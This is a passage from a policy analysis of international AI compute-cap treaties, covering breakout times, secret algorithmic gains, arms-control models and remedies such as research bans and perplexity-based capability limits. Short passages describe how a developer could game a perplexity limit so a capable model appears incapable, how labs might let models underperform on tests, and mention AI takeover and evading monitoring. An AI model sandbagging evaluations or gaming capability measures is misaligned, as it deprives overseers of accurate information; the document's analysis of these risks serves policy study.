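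However, if the cap leaves research unrestricted, an outsider could copy whatever the members published and try to steal the rest, so its methods would improve at a rate closer to the members' than if it worked alone. It would have to make most discoveries itself if the treaty restricted research. The treaties that talent-rich states like best therefore also help outsiders most.

Research restrictions give scientists whose work becomes illegal a reason to move abroad. The MIRI team warns that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could greatly help a programme outside the treaty. It proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research and making those who continue banned work abroad risk arrest. Members could also move secret research to a country outside the treaty, which would make members distrust one another.

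A state with many skilled researchers but few chips would keep its research if it stayed outside the cap, but it would lose access to new hardware. Britain or France would probably find this a bad trade if the United States and China had both signed, since members could also ban imports of its AI services. If only one of them had signed, the other could sell the outsider chips or rent it computing power, which would make refusing much more attractive.

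The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to a state that pursues forbidden weapons. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Severe sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons, and other states have lived with that. The team believes that one reckless project that reached superintelligence could make every member's caution useless, so the treaty it proposes would have to be far better at stopping determined outsiders.

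## How far signatories would trust one another

A state that signs a compute cap needs to trust that the other members will obey it (trust in compliance) and that none of them will pull far ahead while obeying it (trust in parity). Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips, but a member with better algorithms can pull ahead with the same number of chips. A state can therefore be sure that its rivals comply and still fear that it is falling behind.

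### Compliance and parity

Chip monitoring is designed to work between governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, and would also let the United States and China use their own intelligence services to check compliance. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres and question them about their work, which would make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. Barnett describes a last resort for states that come to doubt the monitoring devices, in which owners switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be very expensive but would leave little room for doubt about compliance.

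Verifying that a chip is switched off would not make signatories any more confident that they were at parity, because it would not reveal the methods the chip's owner would run on it.

A signatory that is unsure whether a rival has better algorithms may also come to doubt that the rival is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring has to cover more compute as algorithms and hardware improve. Inspectors who don't know how efficient a rival's algorithms are can't tell how small a group of chips they should be looking for. If the rival had secretly made its algorithms ten times more efficient, 16 unmonitored H100s could do the work of 160.

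### Breakout time

Suppose a state leaves the treaty to train a model as strong as one that would need 10²⁶ FLOP with publicly known methods. That is a hundred times the strictest proposed limit. The training time is

breakout time = 10²⁶ / (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × secret gain)

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, needs about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the state has secretly made its training methods ten times as efficient, the same cluster can get an equivalent result in about 29 days.

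Other members have to notice the run, agree on a response and carry it out before the run finishes. Inspectors who visit once a month would have nine chances to discover a 290-day run, but a 29-day run could fit between two visits. A rival with the same number of chips but only the public methods could start on the same day and finish about 260 days after the 29-day run ended.

| H100s available | No secret gain | Threefold gain | Tenfold gain |
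|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1 day | 7 hours |

These are minimum times, since a real project would also have to prepare data, fix faults and put the model through post-training. Even so, the table shows that a secret gain matters most to a state with few chips. A state with a million H100s could break out so quickly, even with known methods, that its rivals would have to rely on the threat of retaliation. A state with a thousand would need almost eight years with known methods, making the attempt nearly pointless, but less than ten months with a tenfold gain. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A better algorithm would make those stockpiles much more dangerous.

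*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents a model that focuses on the time available to respond to cheating. Two countries, one six months behind the other, stop advancing their AI but continue safety research. Each can secretly resume development, and each pays to monitor the other. Installed compute keeps doubling every six months, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years.

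Gan calculates that once this time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because the lag, the costs and the value of cooperation are all assumptions.

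A cap on total chips would stop the growth in compute that shortens the time to react in Gan's example. Secret research would shorten it again, and members would know that they had less time but not how much less. The more a treaty equalized compute, the less time each side would have to react. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

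### Setting the next limit

Signatories to a tightening cap need an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving. One approach, which Ho and colleagues used to check their own estimates, is to look for newer models that match an earlier leading model with less training compute. This works only for models whose scores and compute are known. If a laboratory withholds its best model, or lets it do badly on the tests, the estimate will be too low.

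Negotiators would also have to agree on a reference algorithm for measuring efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues stress that an efficiency trend means little without a fixed reference, and that an old one can overstate progress compared with current models. A government that wanted to cut the cap slowly could reasonably argue for a recent baseline.

Suppose known methods improve threefold a year, so the treaty cuts the compute cap to a third of its previous level each year. One state secretly improves its methods sixfold a year. Its effective compute is then twice the intended level (6/3) after one year, four times after two years, and 32 times after five, without any breach of the treaty. If the state reported its progress, the next cut would remove the extra capability.

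Economists know this problem as the ratchet effect, and Soviet factories are the standard example. A manager who beat this year's target got a bonus but also a higher target next year. Martin Weitzman analysed the manager's choice in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). If planners add a fraction λ of any overshoot to the next target, and the manager discounts the future at a rate r per year, the share of the bonus that the manager really keeps is

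r / (r + λ)

If r is 10 per cent and λ is one half, this is a sixth. A manager who receives $60 for an extra unit of output today loses $50 in later bonuses, so working harder rarely pays. If a cap cancels all known progress, λ is 1 and about an eleventh of the reward is left.

Weitzman's planners can see what the factory produces, so the manager can keep the target low only by producing less. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole (1985), models a situation closer to the treaty's. The planner there doesn't know how productive a firm is and can't promise to ignore what it learns. An efficient firm may then imitate an inefficient one at first to get easier terms later, and the planner has to offer stronger rewards early to find out how productive the firm is.

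A state under a compute cap has an easier time than either kind of manager. It can keep the limit high just by staying quiet about its research, without slowing that research, and it can keep using the new methods in every legal run.

The comparison fits badly in another respect, because a factory's new target applies to that factory alone, while a lower cap applies to every member. Suppose the state with sixfold progress reports it truthfully after one year, and the treaty cuts the cap to a sixth instead of a third. That state's effective compute falls from twice the intended level to the intended level, while its rivals' falls from the intended level to half of it, so the state keeps its two-to-one lead.

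A government that cares only about its lead therefore loses nothing by admitting how efficient its methods are, provided it can keep the methods secret. But a government may understate its efficiency because it wants stronger models to earn money or to use in weapons, regardless of its lead. It may also fear that inspectors will ask for proof, or that rivals will search harder once they know more efficient methods exist.

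A talent-rich state that can't afford the largest legal training run gains on its richer rivals when the cap falls, so it might exaggerate its algorithmic progress to get the cap lowered. Members would then have to consider that any declaration might overstate or understate progress.

The theory also implies that the planner can avoid this problem by committing in advance. If the treaty fixed its cuts for the next five years regardless of what anyone disclosed, a state would have much less to gain from hiding its progress. But nobody could correct the schedule if it turned out to be wrong, and published estimates of yearly progress range from 1.5-fold to more than tenfold.

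### Models of hidden arming

Arms control scholars study a more general version of the trust problem. Arms races are expensive, and a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting others inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments so seldom do this.

In their model one state may arm and another watches it. In each period the first state chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in weapons, which succeeds with probability λ (here a chance of success, unrelated to Weitzman's λ). The second state detects an unsuccessful investment with probability τ. If it discovers cheating, the deal ends in an arms race or war. Leaving out the small effect of discounting over one period, the first state complies if

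[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the deal's total benefit to both sides, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. G is what the first state would gain from having the weapons rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying to get them.

The faster a breakout could succeed, the more likely detection has to be for the deal to hold, as some invented numbers show. Let S be 20, G 100 and k 2. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least a third. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the chance of detection has to be at least 88 per cent. A secret improvement in efficiency would have a similar effect, and the watching state wouldn't know that its monitoring had become inadequate.

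More inspection can't always solve the problem, because inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating, and what else they learn may help their own government in a war or an arms race. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the state being inspected, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

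They support this with several cases. Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow it. Between the world wars, France wanted thorough inspections of German arms, while Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its own weaknesses. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspectors. The naval treaties that left quality unrestricted may therefore have succeeded partly because no country had to open its shipyards to inspectors.

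Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into bombs. Production needs a few large, slow plants that are hard to disguise, while bomb-making is small and quick and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more to verify a ban on it. Large clusters of chips resemble the plants, but algorithmic research resembles bomb-making because inspectors would have to read secret training code to judge it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own plan, though they consider them worth accepting.

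Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since applied the argument to AI. In their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that verification would expose both economic and military secrets. This seems about right for algorithms but too pessimistic for a limit on chips.

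The original model is too optimistic here because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone finds out as soon as an attempt to arm succeeds. But a successful search for a better algorithm may stay secret for years.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies what states do when they fear a change in power they can't see. It assumes that such changes come mostly from decisions to invest in arms rather than from economic growth. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. Otherwise, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

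In a simple version, the rival acts if

probability of a secret advance × loss from it > cost of acting

If a state would lose 500 from a rival's cheating and 80 from a war, a 16 per cent suspicion of cheating is enough to make attacking worthwhile. A state that acted at that threshold would be attacking an innocent rival at least four times out of five.

Bombing a data centre destroys chips but not a method that researchers remember, so war is a poor response to the fear that a rival is secretly improving its algorithms. A state with that fear is more likely to leave the treaty, which would also do it less harm than a war. If leaving means a loss of 20, a suspicion of 4 per cent is enough to justify it. Distrust over algorithms therefore seems more likely to wreck the treaty than to start a war, although a race that follows could still end in one.

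*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that more openness isn't always safer. In its model, two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has a fixed level of research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its use of the technology is to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A race is "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely.

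The result depends on the gap between the states. When each can see the other's capability, a state that is far behind has little reason to cut corners, and the leader can afford to be careful. Two states that find they are nearly level both cut safety drastically. If the stronger state is certain to win, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is

safety = gap / enmity (at most 1)

where enmity, from 0 to 1, measures how bad it is to lose to the other side. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows complete safety, while a gap of 0.09 leads the leader to accept a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

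Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in less decisive races it is safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. In highly decisive races between bitter rivals, public knowledge can be more dangerous. They say two historical cases fit this pattern. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when it and the United States were close in capability, and a space race followed. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and its rivals didn't respond with programmes of their own.

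This complicates the usual case for openness, since a cap that narrows the gap between states also creates the conditions in which seeing each other's progress can be most dangerous. But the states in the model choose only once and have no treaty to lose, so the model describes a race after an agreement has collapsed better than it describes how states would behave while one is in force.

The last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how delays in seeing a rival's progress affect an agreement. In the model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. If the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, so a company that breaks an understanding to go slowly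 can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

Trust matters only when the risk of disaster is in the middle of the paper's range. If the risk is low, joint restraint fails however short the lag. If it is high enough, restraint can survive any lag, because a company whose rival goes slowly does best to go slowly too, even if it could speed up unseen. In between, restraint survives only up to a critical lag, which is sensitive to the risk. With the profit and discount values from one of the paper's examples, and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising the risk by a fifth makes the critical lag 2.3 times as long.

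Governments that see AI as very dangerous could therefore tolerate a good deal of secrecy, but even complete openness would do little to reassure a government that dismisses the danger. However, in the model every hidden advance eventually comes to light, because a company has to release an AI system to earn money from it. A government may instead keep a method secret and in reserve until it leaves the treaty.

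### Reasons the distrust might stay limited

Leakage limits how much a state can gain from secret methods. In the earlier example, known methods improved threefold a year and one state's secret methods improved sixfold. If the other members learn these methods after a delay, the treaty can account for them from then on.

| Years after the cap begins | Excess over the intended level if nothing leaks | If methods leak after a year | If methods leak after six months |
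|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |

In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from what it picks up from the leader. That number follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If it is roughly right, most secrets wouldn't stay secret long enough to ruin a treaty.

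Leaks of algorithmic methods limit the real gap in efficiency between signatories more than they limit suspicion about it, because a state that has stolen three of its rival's methods doesn't know how many more, if any, the rival has.

Uncertainty could itself discourage cheating. A state with a secret tenfold gain can't be sure it is ahead, since its rival may have secretly made an equal gain. If it breaks out, it may start a race that it loses. Research on war and shifting power offers some support for this. Models of war usually assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and it finds that models without this uncertainty predict too much war. But these estimates depend on capabilities that states can at least partly observe, and a rival's algorithms are unusually hard to observe.

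The missile race of the late 1950s is a less comforting example. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the Americans built faster. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. Soviet biologists likewise kept working on biological weapons for years, believing that America still had a secret programme.

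Leaving the treaty would be a gamble for a government unsure of its rival's algorithms. That uncertainty seems to give it good reason to stay for now, and equally good reason to fund a secret programme in case it has to leave later. The treaty could survive for a long time while its signatories secretly race to improve their algorithms.

Researchers disagree about how long is too long. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, argues that the main danger is an extended period of ambiguity before AI matches people at most tasks, because states may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster and more transparent development could be more stable. A compute cap would deliberately prolong that period, and if the cap drove research into secrecy, it would also make the period more ambiguous. In the same volume, Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite view, that the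 speed of the race leads developers to neglect safety.

A margin of safety is the most practical of the replies. Negotiators could set the cap well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a state with secret methods would still be unable to train a dangerous model legally. If the margin is a factor of M, and secret methods improve s-fold a year while known ones improve k-fold, it lasts for

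years = log(M) / log(s/k)

With s at 6 and k at 3, a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years and a hundredfold margin lasts 6.6 years. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose is low partly because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. Training DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much compute as that limit.

A safety margin in the training cap protects against dangerous models, but it doesn't restore parity, because a state with better methods stays ahead under any equal cap. It also doesn't give the other members more time to respond to a breakout, since a state that leaves the treaty keeps all its chips. To gain that time, they would need a lower limit on the chips themselves. Cutting a state's stock from 10,000 H100s to 1,000 would exactly cancel a secret tenfold gain in efficiency and bring its breakout time back to 290 days, but the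 state would also lose nine-tenths of the chips that run its hospitals' and companies' AI.

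## Research bans, capability limits and shared methods as remedies

A lower limit on compute gives treaty members more time to react, but it doesn't stop anyone from looking for better algorithms. A treaty could also ban that research, ration the compute it uses, limit how capable finished models may be, or make members share their methods.

### Banning the research

MIRI's draft agreement takes the most direct approach. The text of *Article VIII* lists five kinds of restricted research:

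- better methods for creating frontier models, including anything that makes AI more efficient to develop or use
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or suit consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international agency would classify this research as "controlled" or "banned". Members would have to monitor controlled research, let the agency review it, and prevent banned research. The agency could redraw the boundary as circumstances changed.

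Some of these restrictions help keep inspections effective. Counting the chips in data centres would no longer be much use if developers could train a large model on thousands of home computers, or build a powerful system with an approach that needs little compute.

The notes to Article VIII refer to American atomic secrecy law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Congress loosened the law in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. The notes also mention patent secrecy orders, which the government has placed on hundreds of cryptographic inventions.

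Nobody knows whether the born secret doctrine violates the US constitution's protection of free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled. The writer had pieced the design together without access to classified documents, which suggests that even a strict secrecy law may not keep an idea secret for long.

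A ban on AI research would affect far more people than the ban on bomb designs. It would cover ordinary university teaching and publishing, and even work that only reduces the electricity existing models use. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They expect the restrictions to be fairly broad within AI but hope for negligible harm outside it, and they would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. That exemption could be hard to apply, because a training method that improves a driving system may also improve a language model.

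The ban's effect would depend on how many people obey it. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people and companies follow the law, penalties could include prison, and investors would avoid the legal risk. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

As a rough estimate, suppose research speed is proportional to the square root of effort, as Parrack's figures suggested for compute, and that efficiency would otherwise triple each year. Efficiency would then grow about 1.4-fold a year with a tenth of the research effort, and about 1.1-fold with a hundredth. Better algorithms would take 6.6 or 21 years, respectively, to offset a tenfold cut in the cap, instead of about two.

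However, much of the remaining research would be secret, and few law-abiding researchers would be left to rediscover its results. If one state alone kept up a tenth of the former effort, its methods would be twice as efficient as everyone else's after two years and 5.7 times as efficient after five. In an open race where every method leaked after a year, its methods would stay about three times as efficient. After a little more than three years, a ban could therefore leave honest members further behind a cheat than an open race would.

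The cheat would still be much less dangerous than the leaders of an open race. After five years, its methods would be 5.7 times as efficient as at the start, whereas unrestricted research would have made everyone's methods 243 times as efficient. A government that fears catastrophe more than losing its position should therefore accept the risk of cheating.

Scher and colleagues would restrict legal medium-sized training runs to approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, to prevent the use of secret methods in declared facilities.

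### Rationing compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for that work and 19 per cent to serve customers. The company would log and classify every job on its chips, then publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

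Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

Cutting research from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's compute would leave it with less than a quarter of its former experiments. Its research would slow to about half speed under the square-root rule. Slowing it to a tenth would require capping research at about 0.6 per cent of compute.

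A cap set as a percentage also loosens whenever a company buys more chips. If its total compute doubled every year, a 15 per cent cap would, after about two years, allow as much research compute as the company used before the cap. A treaty meant to last would therefore need to limit research to a fixed number of FLOP or also limit total chips.

Even a very low cap would still allow small experiments. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That may be reasonable for a company that depends on thousands of large tests. But about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have fit on eight H100s, so a state could still do much of the early work on new methods. The cap would mainly slow the larger tests that show which of those methods are worth using.

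The cap would also stop some harmless research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave useful capability research uncounted. They exempt some narrow safety research and product development, but suggest dropping those exemptions if the rules prove too hard to apply. A safety team that needed to train stronger models for its experiments would then have to compete for compute with colleagues training models to sell.

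A treaty would face the same problem outside AI companies. If weather forecasting were exempt, a government could describe a test of a new training method as work on a weather model, but without an exemption, meteorologists would need a share of the allowance.

This cap's main advantage is that auditors can check how much compute a project uses without learning what it has discovered. In a fuller version of the proposal with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research every two weeks. Companies could therefore keep their most valuable methods out of the reports.

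Dean and Larsen admit that basic logging isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent might really be using 21, which would speed up its research by nearly a fifth. The larger risk under a treaty is a government laboratory whose chips are not logged at all.

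Companies have begun to disclose this kind of information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may surpass people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company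 that broke it.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for the measure a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The calculation begins with the model's loss. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower scores. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

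A limit on loss would account for algorithmic gains automatically. Suppose a treaty sets the limit at the loss that public methods reach with 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with secret methods ten times as efficient would reach it with 10²³ FLOP and then have to stop. Under a compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could keep training and get a much stronger model.

Negotiators would no longer need to estimate how fast algorithms were improving or keep lowering the cap to match, and states would have less reason to hide their progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who similarly prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because more efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

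Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by setting up training and testing differently, and a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

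Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Loss measures the model before that stage. Kaplan's examples compare loss with a capability index called AECI.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
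| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. If AECI uses the same scale as the index that Cunningham and colleagues used, those 22 points correspond to nearly a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit set between their losses would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

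Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the closed models of the leading companies behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown might be smaller, because the developers in his data could also improve pretraining, and a cap would free some of that effort for reinforcement learning.

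A limit on loss could therefore replace a secret race for better pretraining with one for better reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train models and have them ready when the limit rises.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stock of unused methods an overhang, which others could steal and a company that broke the agreement could use to return quickly to nearly its original path. They still support a perplexity limit, because a delay is worthwhile unless the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time does good. They would support it much more strongly if it came with limits on algorithmic progress, but those limits would bring back many of the difficulties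 of a research ban.

Larsen and colleagues also show how a developer could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter. A single such token makes the perplexity infinite, so the model would appear incapable and well within the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer might find subtler ones, such as training on text that worsens the score in a way that is hard to reverse.

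Comparing models honestly is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that divides it into 125 has a loss of 0.8 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared test.

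Cheating is harder to deal with, because auditors might have to read a developer's training algorithms and data. Between rival states, such audits would expose the secrets each side most wants to protect.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This broader index would count gains from reinforcement learning, but some of its measures are also hard to check. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. If an American company won't let an American evaluator publish such evidence, China and the United States are unlikely to share it with each other.

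A capability limit wouldn't make chip inspections unnecessary either. Inspectors can't measure a model they don't know exists, so they would still have to look for hidden data centres, and better algorithms would make those centres harder to find every year.

### Sharing methods among members

Treaty members could instead agree to share their best training methods with one another. If everyone complied, nobody would have a secret lead, and negotiators would know exactly how efficient the members' algorithms were.

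Sharing methods also makes every member more efficient, which weakens the treaty's caps. Suppose one state has secretly doubled the efficiency of its methods and another has tripled it. If the gains multiply when combined, both states have a sixfold gain after sharing. To keep effective compute at the level the treaty intended, negotiators would have to cut a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²³ and an allowance of sixteen unmonitored H100s to fewer than three.

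Sharing methods would also give members less time to respond to a breakout. With 10,000 H100s, the two states would have needed 145 and 97 days to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using their own methods, but either would need only 48 days using the combined methods.

Outsiders would benefit if the shared methods leaked. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil. Sharing has the opposite effect, because a spy in any member state could steal the best methods from all of them. A sixfold efficiency gain would save an outsider about 1.6 years of research at the usual rate of improvement, threefold a year.

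Rivals may not believe an offer to share. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously when the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. A state that offered to share its training methods could hand over the second-best ones and keep the best.

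Members could reduce the temptation to withhold methods by combining sharing with the whitelist that Scher and colleagues suggest for research bans. Declared training runs could use only methods from a common library, and inspectors would check the code. A state that withheld a method would then gain nothing from it while it trained only in declared facilities. It could still save the method for a breakout, so sharing would restore parity more reliably than it would prevent cheating.

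Sharing might also slow research, because a government that has to give each discovery to its rivals gains no lasting advantage over them by funding the work, although it can still benefit from cheaper and better AI. Companies would lose more, since their methods are commercial property, and would probably demand compensation.

### What different states would prefer

The table leaves out the value of greater safety, which every state would share.

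| Remedy | Effect on secret leads | What inspectors need to examine | Most attractive to | Least attractive to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | They grow slowly, but few rivals rediscover the methods | Researchers, training code and hidden chips | States ahead in methods; the Gulf states | Britain, Canada and France |
| Cap on research compute | They take longer to build up | Records of chip use, and hidden chips | The Gulf states | The United States, if every state gets the same allowance |
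| Capability limit | They bring no advantage in whatever the limit measures | Models, the code and data behind them, and hidden chips | States some way below the limit | The leading state |
| Shared methods | They disappear from declared runs | Training code, and hidden chips | The Gulf states | States whose main advantage is talent |

China's view of a research ban would depend partly on the ban's chip clauses. China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States obtains from Nvidia, and *Article VIII* restricts advances in chip manufacturing and design. The ban would therefore preserve the gap in chip manufacturing as well as any gap in algorithms.

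A cap on research compute could favour the United States or China, depending on how it is set. If every country may use 15 per cent of its compute for research, the United States keeps its lead over China of about nine to one in experiments. If every country gets the same number of FLOP, it loses that lead. Britain, Canada and France would also prefer equal allowances, provided the allowance were small enough for them to use in full. The Gulf states could accept either version, because companies would have more chips left to serve customers, the business Gulf data centres can most easily join.

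Under a capability limit, the leading state has to wait while the others catch up. A talent-rich state can reach the limit with efficient methods and a compute-rich state with more chips, so neither advantage gives a state a much better top model. China would not be stuck permanently in second place, at least if the limit also covered reinforcement learning. The United States could still run many more copies of its models.

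Shared methods would be worth most to a Gulf state with plenty of chips and few researchers. Britain would give up its main advantage and get little in return unless other members paid for its discoveries or gave it access to their chips.

Sharing could also make a research ban easier for China to accept. If members pooled their methods once, on the day research stopped, no state would begin the ban with worse known algorithms than its rivals. The United States would give up any lead in methods, and the treaty would need one large cut in the compute cap, but negotiators wouldn't have to repeat the exchange every year.
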